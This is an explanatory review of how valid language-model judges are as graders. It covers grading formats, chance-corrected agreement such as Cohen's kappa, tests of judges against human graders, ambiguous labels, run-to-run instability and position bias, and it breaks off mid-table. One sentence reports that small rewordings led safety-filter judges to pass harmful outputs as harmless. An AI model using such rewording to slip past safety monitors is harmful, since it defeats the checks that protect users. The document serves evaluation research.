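# The validity of language-model judges across task types, including time-sensitive answers

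## What a language-model judge does, and what makes a verdict valid

A language-model judge, or LLM judge, is a language model prompted or trained to grade, rank or label another system's output. Developers use judges to compare chatbots, score benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions), label data and supply feedback during training. The result is usually a number, which readers interpret as the share of correct answers, the quality of the prose or the safety of a model. That interpretation is sometimes valid, depending on the question put to the judge, what else the prompt contained and the kind of output under review.

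### One answer, graded five ways

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) includes a question about what the central dogma of molecular biology is, what processes it involves, and who named it. A good answer says that cells copy DNA into RNA (transcription) and use the RNA to build proteins (translation), and that Francis Crick coined the term in 1958.

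In a pairwise comparison, the judge receives a question with two answers and returns A, B or a tie. Zheng and colleagues wrote a prompt that has the judge explain its choice briefly before giving a verdict and weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. In their example, one answer was a copy of the other, padded by listing the same two processes twice in different words. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 picked the padded copy for its detail, while GPT-4 picked the shorter answer.

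In single-answer grading, the judge reads one answer on its own and gives it a score, such as 8 out of 10. This takes fewer judgments when there are many systems to compare, since the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems. But an 8 has no fixed meaning, and Zheng and colleagues expected such scores to change more than pairwise verdicts when the judge model changes. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) summarizes earlier research as finding that pairwise verdicts agree better with people but give more weight to superficial traits such as length and tone, while single scores are more vulnerable to answers written to fool the judge. *From Generation to Judgment*, a survey by Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), also includes listwise judging, in which the judge compares three or more answers at once.

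A rubric replaces the overall impression with yes/no items, such as whether the answer names transcription, names translation and credits Crick. A program then counts the items marked yes. Whoever writes the items decides what counts, so the judge has less room to apply its own idea of quality, but a serious error that no item covers doesn't lower the score. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) uses a closely related format in which the judge fills in five closed fields in a fixed order and a program turns the choices into a score.

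The judge may also see a reference answer, which the evaluators take as correct. It then only has to decide whether the two answers mean the same thing. Under a prompt in *Multi-Step Tool-Calling over Korean Open Public APIs* (2026), the judge is "NOT expected to derive or infer a new correct answer". It should accept synonyms and paraphrases and reject an answer that contradicts itself. Any fault in the reference carries over to the judge's assessment. For example, Crick introduced the central dogma in a 1957 lecture and published the lecture in 1958, so a judge given 1958 as the reference might fail an answer of 1957, which a biologist would accept.

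In reference-free judging, the judge must decide for itself what is correct. The pairwise and single-answer prompts described above are both reference-free, though either could include a reference. Without documents or search, a reference-free judge relies on parametric knowledge, which is what the model learned in training. That knowledge stops at the knowledge cutoff, the date after which the training data contain little or nothing.

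The training cutoff hardly matters for questions about the central dogma, but it matters a great deal for time-sensitive answers, whose correctness depends on the date of the question. In *AusClinBench*, Epstein (2026) asked 28 models 142 questions about current Australian clinical rules (drug subsidies, billing items, vaccine schedules). Answering from memory, the models got between 51.5% and 92.7% right. Epstein then repeated the questions with the text of the governing rule in the prompt. Of 791 failures, 684 were cases where a model answered wrongly from memory but correctly with the rule. Although these models were answering questions rather than judging, a reference-free judge marking their answers would rely on the same kind of memory.

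### Why judges spread

The oldest automatic grader compares strings, and it fails on correct answers that use other words. *PoTRE* (2026) reports that strict matching rejected 7/5 where the key had 1.4, "Option I" where it had "I", and "Aspergillosis" where it had "Fungal infection". Feng and colleagues tested exact match on 141 short answers that people had labelled, and it rejected 48 of the 115 correct answers and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. A looser rule, which accepts any answer containing the reference, rejected only 19 correct answers but accepted two wrong ones. Older measures of word overlap such as BLEU and ROUGE, which researchers devised for translation and summaries, do poorly on open-ended text for similar reasons.

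String matching still works where the evaluator can control the form of the answer, which isn't possible with an essay. Epstein made models fill in named fields, nearly all of them numbers, yes/no values or choices from a closed list, and needed no judge.

People can grade essays, but they are slow and must be paid. Zheng and colleagues recruited 58 expert labellers, mostly graduate students, and collected about 3,000 votes. For *Reliability without Validity* (2026), Norman, Rivera and Hughes collected roughly 541,000 verdicts from 21 LLM judges in five weeks that spring.

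Another alternative is execution-based evaluation, which uses fixed tests to run the output or check the state it leaves behind. It suits tasks such as writing a sorting function or changing a flight booking, but it can't grade a travel blog post about Hawaii, one of the tasks in MT-Bench.

The 2023 paper that introduced MT-Bench gave LLM judging its name and its first systematic study. Zheng's group and others had already tried GPT-4 as a grader, but this paper set out to check its verdicts against people's. The benchmark has 80 two-turn questions, ten in each of eight categories from writing and roleplay to maths and coding. Six models answered them, and GPT-4 and human labellers compared the answers in pairs. On the first turn, leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with the humans 85% of the time, and the humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties and inconsistent verdicts counted,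 the figures fell to 66% and 63%. The reported agreement of "over 80%" made LLM judges respectable, but it describes a 2023 model predicting which chatbot answer people would like, and the paper notes that this single preference combined accuracy, relevance and creativity.

### Repeatable and worthless

Validity is how well a verdict reflects the property the grade is supposed to measure. Reliability is how consistent a judge's verdicts are when it repeats the same measurement.

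A judge that always picks the first of two answers is perfectly repeatable, because it returns the same verdicts whenever it sees the same pairs in the same order. But if the better answer comes first in half the pairs, the judge is right half the time, which is no better than chance. Norman and colleagues use this judge as their limiting case. Two of their 21 real judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, tend toward this pattern, with near-perfect repeatability and a marked position bias, which is a tendency to prefer an answer because of where it appears.

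Running a judge several times and averaging therefore cures only half the trouble. The average has less random error in it, but a systematic error survives any number of repetitions. (Not everyone keeps the two words apart. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) counts accuracy against human labels as one component of "reliability".)

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this distinction experimentally in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*. They compare a judge that is merely stable to a thermometer welded to one reading, which no disturbance can upset and which measures nothing. A valid judge's verdict, they argue, should stay the same when an edit leaves the correct verdict unchanged, and change when a small edit changes the correct verdict. They tested seven judges on whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. The grade should change if "may improve performance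 in this basin" becomes a claim about all basins, but not if the edit only tidies the sentence's register. Human annotators decided which edits should change the verdict.

At a comparable level of stability, verdicts stayed the same under 94.5% of the harmless edits and changed under only 31.9% of the edits that mattered. The second figure comes from one subtle criterion and would presumably be higher for an error such as a wrong sum. But Chen and colleagues also prove that neither rate limits the other, so a long record of stable verdicts is no evidence that a judge reacts to the changes it should.

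When a judge grades answers only as right or wrong, two rates describe its errors. Sensitivity is the share of correct answers it accepts, and specificity is the share of wrong answers it rejects. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the extreme case of a judge that accepts everything. Its sensitivity is 100%, its specificity is zero, and every system it grades gets a perfect score.

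A real case sits in *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a benchmark of legal questions about statutes, where two of the authors graded answers that an LLM judge had also graded. Scaled to 1,000 answers, the results were:

| | People: correct | People: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 612 | 9 |
| Judge: incorrect | 108 | 271 |

The judge accepted 612 of the 720 good answers, a sensitivity of 85%, and rejected 271 of the 280 bad ones, a specificity of about 97%. The overall agreement of 88.3% doesn't show that nearly all the judge's errors are rejections of good answers, for example answers that were true but not specific enough for it.

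### The measurement view

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) takes its vocabulary from the social sciences, where researchers have long had to measure things that can't be measured directly. A construct is the property of interest, such as fluency, helpfulness or safety. Its operationalisation is the procedure that turns the construct into scores. For an LLM judge, this includes the instructions, the rating scale, the choice of model and anything else in the prompt. Validity can fail anywhere between the construct and its operationalisation.

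Their worked example is fluency in SummEval, a set of summaries with human ratings that many studies use to validate LLM judges. The original annotators rated the quality of individual sentences from 1 to 5, with five summaries side by side. Later studies asked their judges to rate fluency from 1 to 3 or from 1 to 100, or to choose between two summaries. One study did not define fluency, and another described the bottom of the scale as "disfluency", which is a speech disorder. Each study compared its judge with the same human ratings, but the procedures differ so much that the correlations are hard to interpret.

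Chehbouni and colleagues then question four assumptions that they find behind the use of judges:

1. *LLM judges can stand in for human judgment.* The usual proof is a correlation with human ratings. That proof is only as good as the ratings, and reviews of human evaluation in the field have found vague instructions, missing definitions and little shared practice.
2. *LLMs are capable evaluators.* Studies have caught judges substituting their own reading of a criterion for the one in the prompt, and mixing up criteria such as fluency and relevance. Their explanations look plausible, but the studies that praise the explanations did not check whether they reflect how the judge reached its verdict.
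3. *LLM judges scale.* At scale, related models end up writing the training data, supplying the feedback and grading the result, and judges tend to favour output from their own family. Judges used as safety filters can also latch on to style. In one study, small changes to the wording led a judge to pass up to 100% of harmful outputs as harmless.
4. *LLM judges are cost-effective.* The price of a verdict leaves out the crowdworkers who lose income, the energy, and the social biases that a judge may carry into everything it grades.

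The objection about human ratings still holds, whichever model does the judging. The objection about capability depends on the model, and the evidence for it dates from mid-2025 or earlier. Norman and colleagues later found that one familiar fault, a preference for longer answers, was close to zero in all 21 of their judges, at least under the single pairwise prompt they used. The argument about cost concerns the consequences of using model judges, and a verdict that puts someone out of work can still be correct. Chehbouni and colleagues count such consequences as part of validity, following one tradition in measurement theory. Under the narrower definition given above, they are a separate reason for caution.

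### Valid for what?

A language model can be a valid judge only with a given prompt, on a given kind of task, and for a given purpose. Even the test that Chen and colleagues propose requires someone to choose the criterion first. For example, rewriting a casual sentence in formal English should change the verdict if the judge is grading tone, but not if it is grading the strength of a claim.

A judge's validity can differ greatly between tasks. Norman and colleagues compared the verdicts of Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Opus 4.6 with human preferences on MT-Bench, using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. Llama scored 0.465 and Claude 0.489, so anyone choosing between them on that evidence would have considered them equal and picked the cheaper one. On JudgeBench, whose labels record objective correctness in areas such as maths and coding, Llama scored 0.283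 and Claude 0.875.

A strong model does not make up for a badly chosen question. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) re-examines a study of AI agents working in a team. The study was intended to count falsehoods that an agent asserted, but its scoring counted any statement incompatible with the facts, including an agent's report that a teammate had got something wrong. Three capable judges reproduced the error when their labels were scored in the same way. The miscounting was correlated with the condition the study was testing, so it biased the comparison, whereas random mistakes would only have added noise.

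Whether a judge's verdicts are valid also depends on their purpose, even when the task and prompt stay the same. The judge in *Beyond Case Law* accepts about 3% of wrong answers, so it is a decent filter for someone who wants to keep bad legal answers away from users and can accept losing some good ones. Someone who used the same verdicts to report the system's accuracy would publish a figure of 62%, while the human graders found 72%.

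## Agreement with human graders and what it proves

Agreement with human graders, the usual argument for an LLM judge, shows that the judge's verdicts are valid only if four conditions hold. The agreement has to exceed chance, and it has to be high compared with how well people agree with each other. The human labels have to record the property that the judge is supposed to measure. And each item has to have a single right label.

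### Agreement by chance

Two graders who never read the answers will still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

A is the share of items on which the two graders agree, and C is the share on which they would agree by chance. Multiplying the two graders' rates of using each label and adding up the products gives C. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and a κ of 0 means agreement no better than chance.

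Suppose a person and a judge check the same 100 chatbot replies for safety:

| | Person: safe | Person: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: safe | 91 | 4 |
| Judge: unsafe | 4 | 1 |

They agree on 92 of the 100 replies, but each calls 95 replies safe, so C is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.905, and κ is 0.015 / 0.095, or about 0.16. The judge catches one of the five unsafe replies. The judge of legal answers in *Beyond Case Law* had a lower raw agreement of 88.3%, but its κ works out to 0.74. The human graders there rejected 28% of the answers, so a judge that accepted nearly everything would often have disagreed with them.

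Published figures can mislead in the same way. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), judges graded how AI agents called software tools. Without reference answers, pairs of judges agreed 92.6% of the time on average, with a mean κ of 0.559. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), two judges sorted answers into three classes and agreed on 94.4% of them, with a κ of 0.92. The raw agreement rates are almost equal, but combined with the κ values they imply chance agreement of roughly 83% in the first study and 30% in the second.

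κ has a weakness of its own, which is that it depends on the mix of labels. Norman and colleagues ran into the extreme case with RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is marked as the better. The standard loading code puts the better answer first every time. The correct label is then always "first", A and C are equal, and κ is exactly zero for every judge, however good. After they shuffled the order, κ ranged from 0.616 to 0.898.

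### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

That study is the largest test so far of how well judges agree with existing labels. In March and April 2026, Norman and colleagues ran 21 judges from nine providers on three sets of paired answers. They gave every judge the same pairwise prompt and turned off or minimized reasoning in models that normally reason before answering. The sets were 2,391 pairs from MT-Bench with human preferences (first, second or tie), 350 pairs from JudgeBench labelled for objective correctness, and 2,981 pairs from RewardBench. The judges gave about 541,000 verdicts, including repeat runs and checks for bias.

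On MT-Bench, κ ranged from 0.376 for GPT-5.4-mini to 0.511 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On JudgeBench, it ranged from 0.271 for Mixtral 8x22B to 0.875 for Claude Opus 4.6. MT-Bench scores barely reflect two generations of progress at OpenAI. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 both scored 0.451, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.457. On JudgeBench, the same three models scored 0.309, 0.487 and 0.606.

The order of the judges changes too. Norman and colleagues report shifts of up to 14 places between benchmarks, but their appendix table has one of 15. Llama 3.3 70B is fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 rises from seventeenth to fifth. Ranks exaggerate the instability somewhat. All 21 judges fit within 13.5 points of κ on MT-Bench, so adjacent judges there are less than a point apart on average. JudgeBench has only 350 pairs, so the standard error of a κ like Llama's is about 5 points, which is more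 than the gap between Llama and the judges ranked just above and below it, but too small to explain a spread of 60 points.

So agreement with people's preferences is weak evidence about correctness, as the earlier comparison of Llama and Claude Opus 4.6 suggested. These results cover models released up to March 2026, used with little or no reasoning. Newer judges that reason first would presumably do better on JudgeBench, but it's less clear that they would on MT-Bench, where agreement may already be near its limit.

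### Where the 33-to-41-point gap comes from

Norman and colleagues' main finding is that raw agreement exceeds κ by 33.8 to 41.3 points on MT-Bench. They attribute the gap to chance agreement (C), which is about one third with three balanced labels, and they write that raw agreement of 0.80 to 0.85 then corresponds to a κ near 0.48.

A chance agreement rate of one third does not explain the gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro's raw agreement of 0.849 and its reported κ of 0.511. When both figures cover the same items, κ should be lower than raw agreement by C(1 − A)/(1 − C), where A is raw agreement and C is chance agreement. With C at one third, that is half the rate of disagreement, or about 7.5 points, which would give a κ of 0.77.

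The explanation is almost certainly ties. The raw figure excludes them, as the caption of the appendix table states. The κ seems to include them, because Norman and colleagues list MT-Bench as a three-label task and set chance at one third, which would be wrong for a set without ties. With chance at one third, a κ of 0.511 means that the judge and people agreed on about 67% of all pairs. If the κ does cover ties, adding them accounts for 17.5 points of the 33.8-point gap, and the correction for chance accounts for the other 16.3. The split is about the same for GPT-4o-mini, the judge with the largest gap.

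Other measurements fit this reading. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) counted ties on a small sample of MT-Bench and found that GPT-4o matched the experts' majority label 68% of the time. Norman and colleagues report 83.2% for the same model without ties. The experts in that small sample agreed with each other 66% of the time, with a κ of 0.49, which is the value expected when chance agreement is one third. RewardBench has two labels, so chance agreement is one half, and Claude Opus 4.6's raw agreement of 0.943 should give a κ of 0.886, close to the reported 0.879. JudgeBench fits less well. Gemini 3.1 Pro's raw agreement of 0.964 should give a κ of about 0.93, but the reported value is 0.841, perhaps because the raw figure drops pairs that the judge called a tie.

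The same mismatch probably affects *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025), which reports that human labellers on MT-Bench agreed 82.7% of the time but had a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.478. (Alpha is another chance-corrected measure that can handle many graders and missing labels.) The paper attributes the difference to chance agreement, but with three balanced labels, correcting 82.7% for chance would still give an alpha of about 0.74.

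Norman and colleagues are right that "85% agreement" overstates how well a judge does on MT-Bench, and right to recommend reporting κ. But this doesn't show that 30 or 40 points of the agreement were luck. About half of the gap between agreement and κ comes from dropping the pairs on which people saw no winner, which are presumably the hardest to judge. A κ near 0.5 also looks less bad given that people, measured the same way, reach only 0.48 or 0.49 with each other.

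### How much agreement is enough

A fixed threshold, such as a κ of 0.8, doesn't account for how hard the task is for people. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) used agreement between people as the standard instead. Across 1,994 items with three human labels each, the mean κ between people was 0.801. Of 54 judges, 36 had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the human scores, but only 27 of those also had a κ in the human range. Correlation doesn't detect a constant error, so a judge that scored every answer one point higher than people did would still correlate perfectly with them, despite never giving the same score.

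Calderon and colleagues turned the comparison with people into a statistical test, which asks whether a judge could replace one of the graders. It works as follows:

1. At least three people label a sample of items, usually 50 to 100, and the judge labels the same items.
2. Leave out one person. For each item, compute the share of the remaining people who chose the judge's label, and the share who chose the label of the person left out. For numerical ratings, use the distance from the others' ratings instead.
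3. The judge wins an item if it matches the others at least as well as the person does. The person wins under the same rule, so a draw counts for both.
4. Subtract an allowance, ε, from the person's win rate, because people cost more. Calderon and colleagues set ε at 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. A t-test then checks whether the judge's win rate is significantly higher than what remains.
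5. Repeat this for every person, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of them.

A judge that wins or draws on 75% of items can beat an expert who wins or draws on 90%, because the allowance lowers the expert's figure to 70%. A judge that passes is therefore good enough for its price, but it can still be worse than the person it replaces.

Calderon and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, two versions of Gemini 1.5, a small Llama 3.1 model, and a small Mistral model on ten datasets. The last two models can't read images, so they were tested on only eight. In the table, κ is Fleiss's kappa, which allows for more than two graders, and r is the average correlation between human graders. The last column shows how many models passed with a plain prompt.

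| Dataset and task | Human graders | Agreement among people | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAX: how two words are related | 8 crowdworkers | κ 0.26 | 2 of 6 |
| LGBTeen: emotional support in chatbot replies | 4 experts | κ 0.53 | 2 of 6 |
| MT-Bench: the better of two conversations | 3 experts | κ 0.49 | 0 of 6 |
| Framing: yes/no questions about climate articles | 4 skilled | κ 0.57 | 5 of 6 |
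| CEBaB-A: sentiment in restaurant reviews | 10 crowdworkers | κ 0.74 | 5 of 6 |
| SummEval: quality of summaries | 3 experts | r 0.74 | 0 of 6 |
| 10K Prompts: quality of prompts | 13 skilled | r 0.41 | 2 of 6 |
| CEBaB-S: star ratings of restaurants | 10 crowdworkers | r 0.67 | 6 of 6 |
| Lesion: features of skin lesions in images | 6 skilled | r 0.77 | 2 of 4 |
| KiloGram: descriptions of abstract shapes | 50 crowdworkers | text similarity 0.28 | 1 of 4 |

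In total, there were 25 passes in 56 attempts. Adding four labelled examples to the prompt enabled two models to pass on SummEval, but no model passed on MT-Bench with any of the prompts.

Raw agreement is a poor guide to which judges pass. GPT-4o matched the majority on only 38% of WAX items but passed, because there are 16 possible labels and people agreed with each other only a third of the time. On MT-Bench it matched 68% and failed. But a fail doesn't prove that the judge is worse than people. GPT-4o's average win rate was 0.77 on both MT-Bench and LGBTeen, with the same allowance for experts, yet it passed only on LGBTeen. Each LGBTeen expert had labelled about 640 items and each MT-Bench expert only about 82, so the MT-Bench sample may have been too small to show anything.

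The test also needs the same people to label every item, which crowdsourced data rarely offer. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It repeatedly draws a panel of human labels for each item, replaces one label with the judge's, and checks whether the panel's alpha falls. By default the swap may raise disagreement by at most a tenth, so if the all-human panel has an alpha of 0.60, the mixed panel must have at least 0.56. Omar, Dror and colleagues ran 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, and found that about 100 items were often enough for the test. With a prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning, judges passed in 71 of 201 cases (35.3%). With the best of five prompts for each judge, they passed in 95 (47.3%), though choosing the prompt by its result presumably inflates that figure. The pass rate hasn't risen much since the first test,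 but the two rates aren't directly comparable because the datasets, the models and the test itself have all changed.

Both tests measure how well a judge agrees with a group of human graders. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for tasks with fixed labels, the ideal judge under their test always returns the majority vote. A judge that spots an error all the graders missed will score worse than they do on that item. This standard is right when people's shared opinion defines the correct label, as with the tone of a restaurant review, but not when the label depends on a fact that the graders can get wrong.

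### What the labels reward

A judge that matches people's labels well above chance might still be measuring something else, if another property predicts the same labels. Chen and colleagues tested how well such labels can be predicted without reading for content. They trained simple predictors to guess which of two answers was labeled as preferred from the answers' length, punctuation, formatting and character patterns. Random guessing would be right half the time.

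The predictors reproduced 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, 62.4% of the labels in both RewardBench and its successor, and 54.7% in RM-Bench, which deliberately varies the style of its answers. (Chen and colleagues report 55–67% across five public sets, but the fifth, HelpSteer2, has ratings instead of pairs, so the range comes from four.) RewardBench was meant to control for length by keeping preferred answers no longer than rejected ones. In the released data this overcorrects, so always picking the shorter answer is right on 59.7% of pairs.

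These figures change how much a judge's agreement with human votes proves. The best judge that Norman and colleagues tested agreed with 85.1% of MT-Bench votes, excluding ties, and a predictor blind to content gets about halfway from chance to that score. Chen and colleagues propose reporting the gap between human agreement and the score of the best content-blind rule, which they call validation power. Human labellers in the original MT-Bench study agreed with each other 81% of the time, excluding ties, so the gap there is only about 14 points. If a label set has no gap, a judge's agreement with it is no evidence that the judge reads for content.

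None of this shows that judges rely on such cues. Chen and colleagues fitted their predictors to each label set, while an off-the-shelf judge gets no such training. The rules also carried over poorly in the two cases where the researchers could test one label set's rule on another. Longer answers may also win votes because they are more complete. Chen and colleagues say they can't tell whether a benchmark is leaky or people really prefer longer answers.

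### Edits that should change the verdict

A more direct test is to change the property being judged and check whether the verdict changes. Chen and colleagues did this in the experiment described earlier, on whether scientific claims go beyond their evidence. Harmless edits altered formatting, word order or register. Some meaningful edits widened the claim, for example by turning "some" into "all", and others made it more emphatic, for example by deleting a hedge. They call the share of harmless edits that leave the verdict unchanged S, and the share of meaningful edits that change it R.

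The test would be circular if a language model decided which edits were meaningful, so three people labelled all 478 edited pairs without knowing which sentence had been edited. The test includes only the 246 meaningful and 96 harmless edits whose effect the majority confirmed. Edits that padded a sentence or added detail dropped out because the annotators couldn't agree on whether the extra words changed the claim, so the test doesn't measure the effect of length.

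Chen and colleagues chose a cut-off for each judge's graded score that kept S at 0.90 or above. R averaged 0.319 but varied widely between judges, with Claude Haiku 4.5 reaching 0.561 and Llama 4 Scout only 0.093. All seven judges did better on edits that widened a claim (38.3% on average) than on edits that made it more emphatic (26.2%). Strengthening a quantifier changed the verdict 44.5% of the time, and deleting a hedge changed it 21.0% of the time. All seven judges are smaller, cheaper models, so these results don't describe the best judges available.

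S and R don't logically limit each other. The harmless edits and the meaningful edits are different inputs, so a judge could have any pair of scores between 0 and 1. For example, a judge that always returns the same verdict has an S of 1 and an R of 0, while one that changes its verdict after every edit has an S of 0 and an R of 1. A simple average gives both judges 0.5, even though neither reads the claim. For any real judge, moving the cut-off usually raises one score and lowers the other, which is why Chen and colleagues compare judges at similar values of S.

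They argue that agreement with people doesn't limit R either, but this depends on the test set. If a test set contained both versions of every claim, correctly labelled, a judge with perfect agreement would necessarily have an R of 1. Agreement limits R only slightly when the test set has few such pairs, as sets of naturally occurring answers usually will. A developer can fix this by adding edited pairs to the validation set.

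### Items with more than one reasonable label

All these comparisons assume that a human label records what the person thinks, but it may not when the task forces people to choose one option. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies items for which a single rater would accept several labels as reasonable because the instructions are vague or the context is missing.

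When raters must label a comment toxic or harmless and they split evenly, half of them may be sure it is toxic and the other half sure it isn't. Or every rater may think it could go either way and pick at random. The labels are the same in both cases, but a moderator might treat the cases differently. If the moderator wants to remove anything that could reasonably count as toxic, all the raters support removal in the second case, but only half do in the first.

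Guerdan and colleagues call all the labels a rater would accept a response set. With the options Yes and No, there are three possible response sets (Yes, No, or both), but forced choices show only how many raters picked Yes and how many picked No, which is not enough to determine the response sets. They prove that one can recover the response sets from forced choices only if the task has a separate option for every possible set, such as a "Maybe" that raters must choose whenever both answers are reasonable.

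This can change which judge looks best. Guerdan and colleagues compared eight models on 11 rating tasks, asking each model both for a single label and for every label it considered reasonable. The models resolved doubtful cases very differently. When a judge chose the negative label for a summary's fluency, the estimated chance that it would also have accepted the positive one ranged from 0.1 to 0.53. In the toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first and Mistral Small seventh when the comparison used forced choices. With response sets, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude's decisions about what to filter were 30% less consistent with people's.

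However, Guerdan and colleagues simulated the human response sets, because the datasets only had forced choices. They varied the chance that a rater who chose the negative label would also have accepted the positive one. The reversal therefore shows what could happen if people resolve doubt differently from judges, but it doesn't establish that Mistral Small was the better judge of toxicity. The models also date from 2024 or earlier. How much the problem matters depends on how many raters would accept both labels. In the simulations, a measure that compared the full spread of forced choices did nearly as well as response sets until the chance of also accepting the positive label reached about 0.2 to 0.3. Measures that reduced each item to a single majority label did worse even below that range.

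Omar and colleagues recommend their test only where human alpha is at least 0.2, because below that the graders agree too little for a judge to preserve their agreement. They also warn that a judge can pass while disagreeing with a minority of the graders, because each label it replaces comes from the whole pool. If the minority matters, as it might when the question is whether a joke insults a particular group, they suggest running the test separately within each group of graders.

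When raters are torn between labels, the remedy takes less work. Guerdan and colleagues recommend adding a well-defined "Maybe" or "Tie" option before labelling starts. If forced choices have already been collected, they suggest returning to a small sample and asking people for both a single choice and every label they would accept. In their simulations, having 100 items rated both ways was enough to choose judges almost as well as with complete response sets.

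## Unstable verdicts and systematic bias

Repeating a judgment reveals random variation, but detecting bias requires changing a detail that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the answers. Some verdicts will change by chance in that test too, so it needs a repeat with nothing changed as a control. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) reports the share of verdicts that stay the same in each case. If 85% stay the same after researchers introduce a bias and 95% stay the same on a plain repeat, the bias accounts for a drop of about 10 percentage points.

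### The same judge, run again

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compare the same pairs of answers 50 times each. There were 29 questions in ten categories, and both answers to each were deliberately good, averaging 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. The flip rate of a question is the share of runs that depart from the most common verdict:

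flip rate = 1 − (runs giving the most common verdict) / (all runs)

If 40 of 50 runs pick the same answer, the flip rate is 20%. The flip rate averaged 13.6% across questions and judges, but the medians were 4% and 6%. Most questions were stable, but 28% had flip rates above 20%, and one reached 56%.

Yagubyan takes the average flip rate to mean that about one verdict in seven would change on a rerun. The true figure is probably higher, because the flip rate measures how often a run disagrees with the majority verdict, not how often two runs disagree with each other. On a question with a 20% flip rate and no ties, two runs disagree 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of the time.

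Some of these flips may not be random. Yagubyan shuffled the order of the answers between trials, so a judge that favors one position would also give different verdicts. The main trials used a temperature of 1 (temperature sets how randomly a model samples its words). At temperature 0, the average flip rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to numerical noise on the provider's servers, but the verdicts on one question still split evenly, which is what position bias would produce if the answers were still shuffled.

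A single run matched the majority verdict from 50 runs 86.6% of the time. Matching it 95% of the time took 11 runs on average, and on the 15 least stable questions, reaching even 90% took 15 runs. These figures measure agreement with the judge's own majority verdict, which may still be wrong.

Scores for individual answers were noisy as well. A single score had a margin of error of about 1.2 points on the ten-point scale, while the average gap between the two answers was 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. When Yagubyan reworded the prompt's instructions without changing their meaning, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases.

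Norman and colleagues measured stability in newer models by running 17 of their judges three to five times per item at temperature 0 and computing Krippendorff's alpha between the runs. Alpha averaged 0.944 on MT-Bench and 0.913 on the harder JudgeBench. Newer models weren't consistently steadier. On MT-Bench, GPT-5.4 scored 0.932, lower than the much older GPT-4o-mini at 0.959.

### When a reliability coefficient describes the answers

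Repeating a judgment costs money, so some evaluators borrow statistics from educational testing that need only one run and no correct labels. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, argues that these statistics can't isolate the judge. The main example is the Kuder–Richardson coefficient, KR-20, which measures whether the items of a test rise and fall together. With K items and an average correlation r between them, its standardized form is:

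K × r / (1 + (K − 1) × r)

Zhu built 210 short answers to science questions, each with a checklist of ten claims that the answer might contain. Because Zhu chose which claims went into each answer, the correct verdicts were known in advance. Claude Haiku 4.5 then marked each claim as present or absent, and 180 of its outputs were usable. It got 4.72% of the individual verdicts wrong. The KR-20 was 0.522 for its verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones.

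The average correlation between claims was 0.098, which gives a KR-20 reliability of 0.52 for ten claims. This number mostly reflects how Zhu distributed the claims among the answers, so an evaluator who took it as the judge's reliability would give a perfect judge the same score. In simulations with the judge's error rate held at 4.72%, changing how much the answers differed in quality moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68.

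Two other borrowed statistics, the dependability index and Livingston–Lewis accuracy, failed the same check. Zhu set pass marks of four to seven claims, and the judge's pass-or-fail decisions were right 90% to 96% of the time. The dependability index, which also runs from 0 to 1 and is easy to mistake for this accuracy, was 0.52 to 0.74 for the judge's verdicts and only 0.54 to 0.68 for the error-free ones. Livingston–Lewis accuracy, which estimates whether a pass would hold for a different sample of claims, was 0.75 to 0.85 for the error-free verdicts.

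The study used one judge and artificial answers, but the argument doesn't depend on either. If the judge and prompt never vary, an analysis of variance can't measure their effect. Zhu recommends computing any coefficient like KR-20 on correct labels too, and varying the prompt's wording to see how much it affects the judge. Comparing the judge's verdicts with the correct labels also revealed a fault that KR-20 could not detect. The judge accepted 10.4% of the claims that were absent but rejected only 0.1% of those that were present.

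### Position

To measure position bias, evaluators show the judge each pair of answers in both orders. An unbiased judge should pick the first slot half the time, whichever answers are better. Norman and colleagues define position bias as the distance between the first slot's share of wins and 0.5. They also report a position flip rate, the share of pairs whose verdict changes when the answers swap places.

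Position bias on MT-Bench ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. The table shows eight of the judges that also took the repeat test.

| Judge | Position bias, MT-Bench | Position flips, MT-Bench | Position flips, JudgeBench | Repeat reliability, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 0.958 |
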